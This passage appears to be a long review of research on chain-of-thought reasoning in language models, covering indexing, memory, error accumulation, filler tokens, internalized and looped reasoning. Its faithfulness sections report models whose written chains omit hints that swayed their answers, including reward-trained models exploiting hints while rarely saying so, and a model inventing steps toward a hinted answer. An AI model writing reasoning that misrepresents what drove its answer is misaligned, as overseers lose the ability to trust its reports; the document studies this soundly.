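If writing helps by allowing more dependent steps, it should help most on problems that need many of them. Pan and colleagues describe a comparison by Sprague and colleagues across 20 sets of test questions that fits this prediction fairly well. Chain-of-thought prompting brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and usually made little difference on questions that mostly test knowledge or common sense. It can even make a model perform worse, for instance on some psychology tasks that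 people also do worse on when they think too hard.

Models that answer without writing sometimes skip the steps instead of doing them internally. In the earlier Kyoto example, a model might have learned that "Kyoto" and "capital" tend to go with "Tokyo" without identifying Japan. When researchers removed questions that allowed such shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. In another experiment, models doing arithmetic internally treated subtraction as if the order of the numbers didn't matter. This worked when the problems followed a fixed template but failed when the researchers shuffled the statements.

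Learning to do the steps internally also takes a lot of training data. Pan and colleagues report that the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, though starting with easier problems reduces it a great deal. A model that writes can reuse the same step repeatedly. This reuse may explain more of the practical benefit of writing than the theorems do, because one-pass failures appear on problems much too short for the theoretical limits to matter.

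Writing does not guarantee success, however. Pan and colleagues cite a study of planning problems with toy blocks, in which worked examples helped only if they closely resembled the new problem. The benefit shrank quickly when the new problem was more complex than the examples. Dallaway's arithmetic network, which also wrote out its steps, had similar trouble with new kinds of problems.

### Finding a result again

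The constructions of Li and colleagues and of Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention can fetch any earlier token, which holds only for text that fits in the context. A longer record has to go into files or a database, and the model then has to find the right part and load it into the context.

*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) compares two ways of organising a model's written record when the model can load only one page at a time. If the pages are in no known order, finding a result among N pages takes (N + 1) ÷ 2 reads on average. If an index narrows the search to one of b branches at each level, finding it takes at most log_b N reads, rounded up, plus one. For a million pages and 100 branches at each level, the index reduces the search from an average of about half a million reads to at most four.

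The difference grows as the model works, because each step adds to the record that later steps have to search. Suppose a model writes one page per step for 1,000 steps and looks up one earlier result at each step. This takes about 250,000 reads without an index, and at most 3,000 with an index that has 100 branches per level.

Database designers have long known this arithmetic. Mainen also tested whether a language model benefits from it, by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to find the value paired with a random number in a store of up to 500 entries, with ten entries on each page.

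| Entries | Pages read, random order | Pages read, sorted | Pages read, with an index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 200 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 500 | 21 | 21 | 1 |

The figures are medians and don't count looking at the index. To check that the model used the index, Mainen scrambled it so it pointed to the wrong pages. With 500 entries, accuracy fell from 94% to 58%.

Sorting the pages should have helped much more than it did. The model could have searched 50 sorted pages in about six reads by opening the middle page, discarding half of the store and repeating. GPT-4o-mini tried this but lost track of which pages it had ruled out. The newer GPT-5.4 searched almost perfectly but still needed about five times as many reads as with an index. The index gives the model less to work out at each step, much as the coffee cups gave Zhang and Norman's students fewer rules to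 remember.

The index was less useful when the pages contained encyclopedia entries. The model recognised the topics and made up answers from what it had learned in training instead of reading the pages. Mainen suggests having language models build indexes, which requires understanding the contents, and having an ordinary program do the lookup.

### Erasing the working and keeping the answer

Another way to deal with a long record is to delete what the model no longer needs. An earlier method, PENCIL, trains a model to mark where a subproblem begins and where its answer begins and ends. When the model writes the last of these marks, a program deletes that subproblem's intermediate steps and keeps only its answer.

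Deleting finished work is a problem if the model needs it again. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. To find the 20th number, a model can first find the 19th and the 18th, which means finding the numbers those depend on, and so on. If it doesn't keep earlier answers, it has to find a number in the sequence 13,529 times, even though only the first 20 are involved.

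Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026), in *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, added a memory that the model can write to and read from. When the model solves a subproblem, it stores the answer under a label. If the same subproblem comes up again, the model writes a request to read that label, and a program inserts the stored answer into the text. This is closer to working on paper than an ordinary chain of thought is, because the model can both clear its working space and return to an old result.

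The researchers trained small models, mostly with between 0.4 million and 25 million weights, on three kinds of problem:

- In the knapsack problem, the model chooses items for a bag of limited capacity so that their total value is as high as possible. Memory made the written solutions slightly longer for small problems, but from about seven items on it made them shorter. It also improved accuracy as the problems got harder.
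- The model also had to find the longest sequence of letters that occurs in the same order in two strings. Here, solutions without memory were at least ten times as long, because the same subproblems come up very often.
- For shortest paths through a network, the researchers used a method that doesn't repeat subproblems. Memory only added work, and the solutions became about twice as long.

A memory helps when the problem makes the model return to earlier results. The models didn't discover for themselves when to store and read those results, because the researchers generated the training examples with a program that already specified this. Whether larger models learn to organise their own notes is a separate question, which matters if a system is to improve by accumulating memory files.

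### How errors add up

The theorems assume a network that never makes a mistake. If instead each step is right 99% of the time and one wrong step spoils the answer, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit products, which is nine for three-digit numbers, 100 for ten-digit numbers and 400 for twenty-digit numbers. A model that got each product right 99% of the time and added perfectly would solve 91%, 37% and 2% of these problems respectively. It would be equally accurate at every step of short and long multiplications, even though its final answers alone might suggest that it could do only the short ones.

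In a 2023 study by Dziri and colleagues, cited by Merrill and Sabharwal, GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent calculations. The cause could be accumulating errors or, in models that answer directly, a lack of depth. Writing more steps adds depth but also creates more chances for error, so the two causes need different remedies. When errors accumulate, a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer chains. If it makes a tenth as many errors per step, it can complete chains about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

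Real errors are not independent. Some language models are more likely to make a mistake when their context already contains their own mistakes. Making these models larger doesn't remove the effect, but recent models trained to reason at length don't show it. When errors cluster, as in Bechtel's proofs, more chains will be entirely correct than the table shows.

Checking each step can make a long chain of reasoning more reliable. Suppose a check catches nine out of ten wrong steps and never rejects a correct one, and the model redoes any step that fails. The error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of getting 100 steps right rises from 37% to about 90%. The model repeats fewer than one step in a hundred, although the checks also take time.

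Checking every step can take far less computation than checking only the final answer. For a calculation of 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy per step, a model that could check only its final answer would need about 23,000 complete attempts on average to get one right. If a perfect check followed every step, the model could repeat only the failed steps and would need about 1,010 steps in all. A written chain makes these intermediate checks possible because another program can read each result before the model uses it.

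The calculation assumes that the check and the step fail for different reasons. A model that has learned the wrong procedure for carrying may approve its own wrong carries every time, however often it checks. Repeating the sum by another method is better, and for some tasks an ordinary program can do the checking. A model also needs a record of the faulty step to repair it. Sung and colleagues point out that a model that deletes its working can't go back through it to find where it went wrong, which is one more reason to store intermediate results before clearing them from the context.

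## Does the written text carry the reasoning?

Someone who multiplies 343 by 822 on paper needs the 686 to get to the end. A language model may not need what it writes, because it could reach an answer in one pass and then write steps that lead to it. Researchers have tested three separate claims about a chain of thought, which are easiest to see with a schoolchild's working:

- The answer depends on the text. If someone changes 686 to 696 halfway through, the final answer changes too.
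- The text states the steps that produced the answer. The child got 686 by multiplying 343 by 2, as the page suggests.
- The text reports everything that influenced the answer. If the child also looked at a neighbour's answer, the page mentions it.

A child who copies a neighbour's answer and then fills in perfect working fails on all three. A child who does the whole sum but looks at the neighbour's answer before choosing between two results fails only on the last.

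### Changing the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on the text it writes. They used a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut each chain short after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there.

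In one problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the whole population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain of thought, the model calculated 6%. This was not among the answer options, so it chose 4.67%.

The table gives results for five of the eight sets. The first two columns of figures show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the chain.

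| Questions | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic from a civil service exam | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

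The written text affected the answers to algebra questions and made them more accurate. It did neither on easy science questions. On logic questions, it often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

Dependence on the text also varied with the model. On seven of the eight sets, writing a chain changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion weights than for the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, larger models depended less on the text, and models of any given size depended less on it when the sums were easier. This is probably because a more capable model can do more of these problems without writing.

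In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a similar test on three newer but much smaller models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or an operation, and others added a confident false statement or ruled out the right answer.

Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, reached a wrong answer after 3.9% of the alterations on school word problems, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so altered steps misled it more often on the sets where it was already less accurate. The 40.9% may be too high, because two human annotators checked a sample of the BIG-Bench Hard cases that a simple rule had counted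 as following the error and relabelled 40% of them as ignoring it.

Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of alteration. When they changed only numbers or operations, the error rate was 3.9% on school word problems and 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. But the type of alteration also matters, at least for arithmetic. On the same arithmetic problems, misleading sentences led to a wrong answer at most 24.2% of the time. We would expect changed numbers to cause more errors than misleading sentences if the model calculates with the numbers it has written.

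The researchers call the text "decorative" on easy tasks, which seems too strong. The question and the earlier steps were still in the context, so a model that read the incorrect step 343 × 2 = 696 could work out 686 again and continue. A chain can be necessary even if the model can replace any single step in it. PaLM, for instance, did far better on school word problems like these when it wrote out the steps.

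A model can also change its answer because the altered text persuades it. Among the exam subjects, Gemma 2 followed the altered text in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on global facts. Questions about global facts involve little calculation, so there may have been no chain of reasoning to disrupt. The false statements probably persuaded a model that was unsure of the answer, much as they might persuade a person.

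### Replacing the text with dots

A model runs another forward pass for every token it writes, so a chain might help even if its words were irrelevant. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the chains with rows of periods, up to the length of the longest chain for each question. Accuracy did not rise, as in Wei and colleagues' earlier test. Lanham's team also had another model reword the chains, and accuracy hardly changed. This is evidence against a hidden code in the choice of words, although rewording would leave a code in the numbers intact.

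Some later models do benefit from filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, a count or the alphabet between a question and the place for its answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. On questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. When it had to recall two facts and add them, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones, and filler placed before the question didn't help.

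The researchers then looked at what the model did at the dots, checking which number its activity favoured most at each layer and position. For a question such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the first number (74) tended to appear at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. The sum (80) appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got such a question wrong, usually both numbers appeared but the sum did not.

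To test whether the answer depended on this activity, they copied the stored keys and values at the dots from one system of equations into another. This changed the answer in 35% of cases and produced the other problem's answer in 6%. The activity at the dots therefore affects the answer, though most of the changed answers were wrong for both problems.

Dots can't do everything that written steps can, because they don't let the model start again from a finished result. The measurements on the equations fit this, since with dots the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as in a single pass without filler, only spread over more positions.

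When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared in the network's activity just before the model wrote it. This is almost inevitable, because the activity has to favour a token before the program is likely to pick it. If the model had solved the equations before it began to write, the later values should have appeared earlier, but on average they didn't.

### What happens between the written steps

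A written step can be necessary for the answer without describing how the model produced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example, in which researchers traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning, and worked out which ones affected which others.

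The model used two main pathways at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums in one pass. Bechtel suspected that he did something similar when he taught logic and gave students reasons for steps he had simply seen.

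The explanation came after the answer, so it can't have helped produce that answer. But if a model writes "6 + 9 = 15" before it answers, later passes can read the 15 and use the carry. The pass that writes 15 still computes the sum in its own way. This matches the 1986 account, in which rules describe the sequence of written steps but not what happens within each one.

Using the same tracing method, the researchers found that the steps Claude wrote before an answer only sometimes matched its internal computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, they found features for the square root of 64, the step it had written. When it needed the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of any calculation, though it claimed to have done one. Given a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to that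 answer.

Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so it could have missed the cosine calculation. The case with the hint is stronger evidence because the researchers found a different process from the one the text described. However, we can't judge from these few examples how often written steps are accurate.

Levy and colleagues explain how a text can be essential to a calculation without explaining it. Their example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, you pair the list so far with itself in reverse order, multiply each pair and add the products:

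1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

A program that writes down each number can use the list to find the next one. But the list doesn't show which formula the program used. A program with a different formula, which gets from 14 to 42 by multiplying by 3, would write the same numbers.

The program could also write only every second number and work out the missing ones each time. Or it could add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 when it reads, so the page would show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program could still use either text, but a reader would misunderstand it. Levy and colleagues therefore describe the tokens as state, meaning stored information that lets a process continue, and say that the text can play this role without being an explanation.

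They go further and say that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation of how the model reached its answer. This is too sweeping, since a text can be both state and explanation. For example, someone who reads the scratchpad for 38 + 47 can follow the calculation from line to line, but can't see how the network adds 8 and 7. A person's written arithmetic also leaves this kind of step out, since it records a product the person recalled but not how they recalled it.

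### Causes that the text leaves out

To test whether a chain reports all the causes of an answer, researchers plant a hint, such as a remark that favours one option. If the model's answer changes when the hint is there, they check whether the chain mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises Anthropic's 2025 study, which used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains mentioned the hints that influenced its answers in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more to earn rewards, their chains mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

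Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions. The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did. The figures depend on what counts as a mention, and three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

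A related analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), separates the chain of thought from the answer that follows it. In 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model, the model mentioned the hint only in the chain 55.4% of the time, only in the answer 0.5%, and in neither 11.8%. In the remaining cases, about a third, it mentioned the hint in both. For these models, the chain is much more complete than the explanation given with the answer.

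*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Some chains that fail the hint test pass other tests of faithfulness. Sampling more chains for each question also made the researchers much more likely to find one that mentioned a professor's suggestion, but not one that mentioned a hint hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares. If models were faithful at random, we would expect a similar increase for every kind of hint. The researchers infer that the professor's suggestion shapes the reasoning even in chains that don't mention it. This is plausible, but someone who sees only one such chain still can't tell that the suggestion was there.

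Omitting the hint from the chain matters less if the model saw the hint but worked out the answer anyway, because the written steps are still real. If the hint decided the answer and the chain gives a different argument for it, the written steps are wrong as well as incomplete. The hint test counts both cases as omissions, so we can't tell from a low score how often the steps are invented.

### Arguments within a chain

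A chain of thought can contain questions about earlier steps and corrections to them, as well as results. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning models do better partly because they simulate a discussion between different points of view. Such a discussion resembles the imagined conversation in the 1986 chapter.

The researchers collected chains for 8,262 problems and had another language model count four behaviours: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling different views. The share of chains that asked and answered questions was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek V3, the related model without the same training in reasoning. The share was 21 points higher for changing perspective and 19 points higher for reconciling views. These comparisons adjust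 for chain length. The behaviours were also more common on harder problems. Reasoning training was therefore associated with more dialogue in the chains, but R1's training could have improved its accuracy by means other than dialogue.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the internal activity of a smaller model that had learned from R1's output. They strengthened a feature that becomes active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", at every token, while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening randomly chosen features linked to conversation also raised accuracy, by about 4 percentage points more than strengthening unrelated features.

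This is good evidence that something connected with the feature improves performance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue. The altered model also checked its results against the target nearly six more times per puzzle and backtracked more often. In a puzzle that people solve by trying combinations, an extra "Oh!" may help only because another attempt follows it. Since the researchers changed the activity at every token, they may also have affected the calculations directly, as well as the text.

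In another experiment, they trained two groups of small models on worked solutions to the same problems, written as dialogues for one group and as monologues for the other. They then trained both groups further by rewarding correct answers. After 40 rounds, the dialogue version of Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%. The gap was larger with Llama-3.2-3B, at 40% against 18% after 150 rounds.

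But a Qwen model that had seen neither kind of solution eventually caught up with the dialogue version. It developed questions and disagreements on its own, though it changed perspective less often after about 160 rounds, as it learned to reach answers with fewer changes. Example dialogues seem to help these small models learn to search and check faster, but they don't seem to be necessary. A more direct test would be to rewrite finished chains as monologues, keeping every attempt and check, and see whether the answers change.

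### Which tasks need the text

If changing the written text alters the answer, and writing it makes the answer more accurate, that is evidence that the text carries the reasoning. Both were true of the 2023 model on algebra word problems. The clearest case is still the small transformers that had to read back their own written results to keep track of swapped objects. The text should also carry the reasoning in long calculations and proofs that a model can't finish in one pass.

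The written text mostly doesn't carry the reasoning when a model already gives the same answer without it, as on easy science questions and short sums. The same is probably true of many questions that only require recalling a fact. On these tasks, a mistaken or misleading sentence can still change the answer if the model is unsure, so the text can affect the answer without being useful. This may also be true of the civil service logic questions, since writing helped the 2023 model so little.

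Whether a model needs the steps it writes depends on its ability as well as the type of task, so the answer can change as models improve. A model that learned to multiply three-digit numbers in one pass could write the partial product 686 before the answer 281,946 without needing it. The same model might need every line it writes to multiply two twenty-digit numbers.

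## Must the symbols stay outside the network?

A network that starts by writing out its steps can later learn to answer without them. This offers a test of the 1986 claim that reasoning in the head derives from reasoning on paper. If the claim also holds for networks, a network should need to learn to write out the steps first, and its internal reasoning should keep some features of the written steps.

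Paul Smolensky, who co-wrote the 1986 chapter, also helped begin this line of work. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained one network to write out multiplications and another to predict the first one's internal activity from the question alone. A third network used the predicted activity to give the answer. This system, built on OpenAI's early model GPT-2 Medium, got 96% of five-digit by five-digit products right, compared with 2% for the same model trained only on questions and answers.

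### Removing the steps one at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that needs only one network. They first train it to write every step, then delete the steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting from the left. For 23 × 12, the working is 46 + 230. With the digits of each number reversed, so that the units come first, the training examples change like this:

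```
start        3 2 × 2 1 =  6 4 + 0 3 2  =  6 7 2
1 removed    3 2 × 2 1 =    4 + 0 3 2  =  6 7 2
3 removed    3 2 × 2 1 =        0 3 2  =  6 7 2
5 removed    3 2 × 2 1 =            2  =  6 7 2
6 removed    3 2 × 2 1 =               =  6 7 2
```

At each stage the network has to make up for a little more missing text. The researchers tried this on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers:

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
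|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes all steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps removed gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

On the largest problems, where the full working takes 246 tokens, the network that answered directly was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote out its working.

Training failed if the researchers removed tokens too quickly, and went much worse if they removed them from the end of the working first. They suspect that the network can spread early steps over all the positions in the question, whereas late steps depend on the early ones and have only a few positions left before the answer.

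The method also has limits. GPT-2 Small could not learn to multiply two 11-digit numbers without writing any steps, though it stayed above 70% accuracy at four times the normal speed when it kept some of them. This fits the 1986 chapter's concession that mental calculation works if the problem is simple enough. On school word problems, Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 51% after the steps were removed and 38% when trained on answers only. Phi-3, a smaller model, lost nearly all the benefit of writing, with scores of 74%, 31% and 28%.

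### What the network does instead

Bai, Pres and colleagues looked inside a network trained this way in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025). It was the smallest that could learn four-digit multiplication, with two layers of four attention heads each. Gradually removing the written steps during training brought it to 100% accuracy. Ordinary training on answers left both this network and a 12-layer one at about 1%.

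The ordinary network still got about 81% of individual digits right. The digits it missed were in the middle of the answer, and the sum 343 × 822 shows why those are the hardest:

| Digit of the answer, from the right | Products that belong to it | Total with carry | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3×2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2nd | 3×2 + 4×2 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 3rd | 3×8 + 4×2 + 3×2 | 39 | 9 | 3 |
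| 4th | 4×8 + 3×2 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 5th | 3×8 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| 6th | none | 2 | 2 | |

A middle digit of the answer depends on several products in its own column and, through the carry, on all the products to its right. When multiplying four-digit numbers, the ordinary network quickly learned the first two digits and the last, later learned the third, and never learned the other four.

In the first layer of the successful network, each head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and the network stores their product at the position it is processing. Many of these positions are digits of the question. To produce each digit of the answer, heads in the second layer fetch the stored products for that column. One direction in the network's activity separates even digits from odd ones, and the five digits in each group form a pentagon. The ordinary network showed no such pattern.

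So the network still keeps partial products in separate places and looks them up, much as a person might on an imagined page, but it works in a different order. The written steps multiplied the whole first number by one digit at a time, while the trained network gathers products column by column. It produces the answer from right to left only because the researchers wrote the digits in that order.

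Bai's team then got the two-layer network to 99% without showing it any written steps, by also training it to predict the "total with carry" for each digit of the answer. The network didn't need a written chain, but the researchers still had to specify which intermediate result mattered. Large amounts of practice on easier problems can also help. Deng and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion weights that learned from a mixture of shorter and longer problems and reached 95% on four-digit multiplication without writing out any steps.

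Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication is difficult because writing the numbers in a line separates digits that must be combined. Wei laid out the product of every pair of binary digits on a grid and trained a network with only 321 weights to update each cell from its neighbours. The network repeats this update until the grid stops changing. After training on numbers of up to six binary digits, it made no errors on test numbers with 4,096 binary digits.

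This is a strong case for external symbols. The grid holds the partial results while a very small network computes each cell's next value, and a program rounds every value to a whole number after each step, so small errors can't build up. Other networks, including a transformer, learned the single step perfectly on the same grid but made errors when they had to repeat it. As with the notations in the 1986 account, much of the insight is in the layout, which came from someone who already knew long multiplication.

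### Why steps can help and then disappear

A network may be unable to learn a skill directly even if its weights can hold the finished skill. Theorists have studied why with a harder version of the odd-or-even task, in which only the 1s at certain positions count and the network isn't told which positions. A guess that includes all the right positions except one does no better than chance, so the final answers give the network no way to improve gradually. Partial results let it improve gradually because each one depends on only a few more positions than the last.

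Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that a simplified transformer can learn this puzzle from partial results and still solve it once those results are removed. Their method removes the partial results a whole level at a time, so a puzzle with 16 hidden positions takes four stages of training. Without partial results, the same kind of training fails with any reasonable amount of data.

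Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved a similar result for a one-layer network. Such a network can represent the solution, but ordinary training can't find it. In this case, the network needs the written steps to learn the skill, but not to use it.

They also trained networks to keep a running total of up to 25 numbers and report only its remainder after division by a number such as 7. Training succeeded with written totals but failed with answers alone. Gradually removing the written totals often worked too, sometimes in a network with a single layer, and widening the network helped more than adding layers. This suggests that the network finds a more parallel method, as Bai's did, rather than carrying out the written steps one by one in successive layers.

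The parallel method was less reliable, however. On sequences with unusual totals, accuracy fell as the researchers removed more of the steps, but it barely fell for networks that wrote every total. The networks that skipped steps were partly using a shortcut that worked on familiar inputs, rather than simply carrying out the same procedure silently.

### Reasoning in hidden states

Latent reasoning keeps the repeated steps but doesn't turn them into words. When a language model finishes a forward pass, its last layer holds a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, from which it works out the probabilities of the next token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced a method called Coconut, which uses the hidden state differently:

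1. The model reads the question and produces a hidden state.
2. The program feeds this state back in as the next input, without choosing a token.
3. The model produces another hidden state, and the program feeds that back too.
4. After some number of such steps, the model returns to choosing tokens and writes the answer.

This resembles the feedback in the networks of Elman and Dallaway. But Coconut learns from written chains by replacing one written step after another with hidden states. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related method, CODI, which trains a model's hidden states to match those of a model that writes out its reasoning. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a training signal for each latent step, which makes training more stable.

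Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth models, run the same layers several times before they produce a token. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, describe the process as

h₀ = P(x),  hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ),  answer = G(h_R)

P turns the input x into a first hidden state, F is the block of repeated layers, and G turns the state after R loops into a prediction. In the Huginn model, F has four layers and receives the original input again in every loop. Looping F this way is closer to settling than an ordinary forward pass is, although the number of loops needn't depend on whether the activity has stabilized.

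Huginn's training scores only the prediction after the last loop, so nobody has to specify what the earlier states should contain. Looping is therefore the better evidence that a network can develop internal steps without copying written ones. The evidence is imperfect, because the text such models learn from is full of people's written reasoning.

Looping seems to help reasoning in particular. Le and colleagues describe a comparison between a 24-layer model and one that ran 12 layers twice. The looped model scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for the 24-layer model, but was worse at predicting ordinary text. They also qualify a proof that loops can reproduce any chain of thought in the same number of steps. The construction needs a wider network and an extra position for every step, so it requires space to store results as well as time to compute them.

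### Written and latent steps compared

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares how many steps each method needs. To compute (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) + (6 + 1) × (7 + 2), a written chain takes seven steps because it produces one result at a time: 5, 9, 7, 9, 45, 63 and 108. A latent model can hold several results in its hidden states, so it can finish in three steps by doing the four inner additions together, then both multiplications, then the last addition.

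The number of written steps generally grows with the total number of operations, while the number of latent steps grows with the longest chain of dependent operations. The latent model has to be large enough to do all the parallel work. Xu and Sato show that when the number of steps grows only as a power of log n, latent steps can solve more problems than the same number of written steps, provided that certain classes of circuits differ. Nobody has proved that they do.

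They also trained small models on four tasks:

| Task | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Finding whether two points connect | 99.0% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.7% | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| Counting the edits between two strings | 90.7% | 76.5% | 94.8% |

Latent reasoning used steps far more efficiently, but with enough steps, written reasoning did as well or slightly better on three of the four tasks. Comparing step counts also favors latent reasoning, because each loop recomputes the whole sequence while a written step mainly processes one new token. Xu and Sato reply that a loop and a written step take similar time on modern hardware, which can do the loop's extra work in parallel.

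Written chains have an advantage when a problem calls for random trials. For example, you can estimate how many ways there are to satisfy a long list of conditions by writing down random candidates, checking each one and counting the successes. A language model can do this in a chain of thought because it chooses its tokens partly at random. The latent steps in Xu and Sato's comparison always turn the same state into the same next state. Xu and Sato show, under another unproved assumption, that some counting problems are therefore feasible only for written chains. In an experiment on colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match, the looped model repeatedly produced a small subset of the valid colourings, while the chain covered them more evenly.

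This advantage comes from the random choice and not from the symbols themselves, so latent steps with some randomness might share it.

### Do mixtures of tokens follow several lines at once?

Soft thinking is a compromise between tokens and hidden states. If a model gives "add" a probability of 60% and "multiply" 40%, the program feeds back a weighted average of the two instead of choosing one. Researchers hoped this would let a model pursue both possibilities in parallel.

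In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on three reasoning models with 32 billion weights each. Soft thinking scored two to six points lower than ordinary token sampling, averaged over eight sets of problems. To find out why, they ran the next pass at each of nearly a million steps with the mixture, with its most probable token alone, and with its second most probable token alone. The mixture usually led to almost the same prediction as the top token. When they made 60–40 mixtures, traces of both continuations appeared in the first two or three layers, and then the weaker one faded.

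When the researchers restored some randomness to the mixtures, the models did better than with ordinary tokens. But these models had learned only from single tokens, so the experiment doesn't show what a model trained on mixtures or hidden states could do. The result does bring to mind the 1986 networks, in which a set of units could hold only one pattern at a time. Xu and Sato's parallel steps require a network that has learned to keep its results separate.

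### The latent-reasoning models of 2026

The strongest looped models with published designs still reason by writing symbols. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released one in November. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model runs its middle layers three times for every token and reaches answers in fewer tokens. It completed 48.2% of the programming tasks in the DeepSWE test, more than any other open-weight model with under 100 billion weights.

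Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped model with 2.6 billion weights, scored 61.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Zhang (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, raised this to 73.3% by comparing the model's final prediction with its prediction from an earlier loop. Wu and colleagues' three models, which are about 12 times as large and don't loop, scored between 72% and 79% with ordinary written reasoning. The test conditions differed, but looping seems to let a small model do much more with the same number of weights.

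The largest looped model may be GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released shortly before *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) was published. The article treats reports about the model's architecture as rumours, so the model's very high scores can't settle how much looping contributes.

### Dispensable, or needed first?

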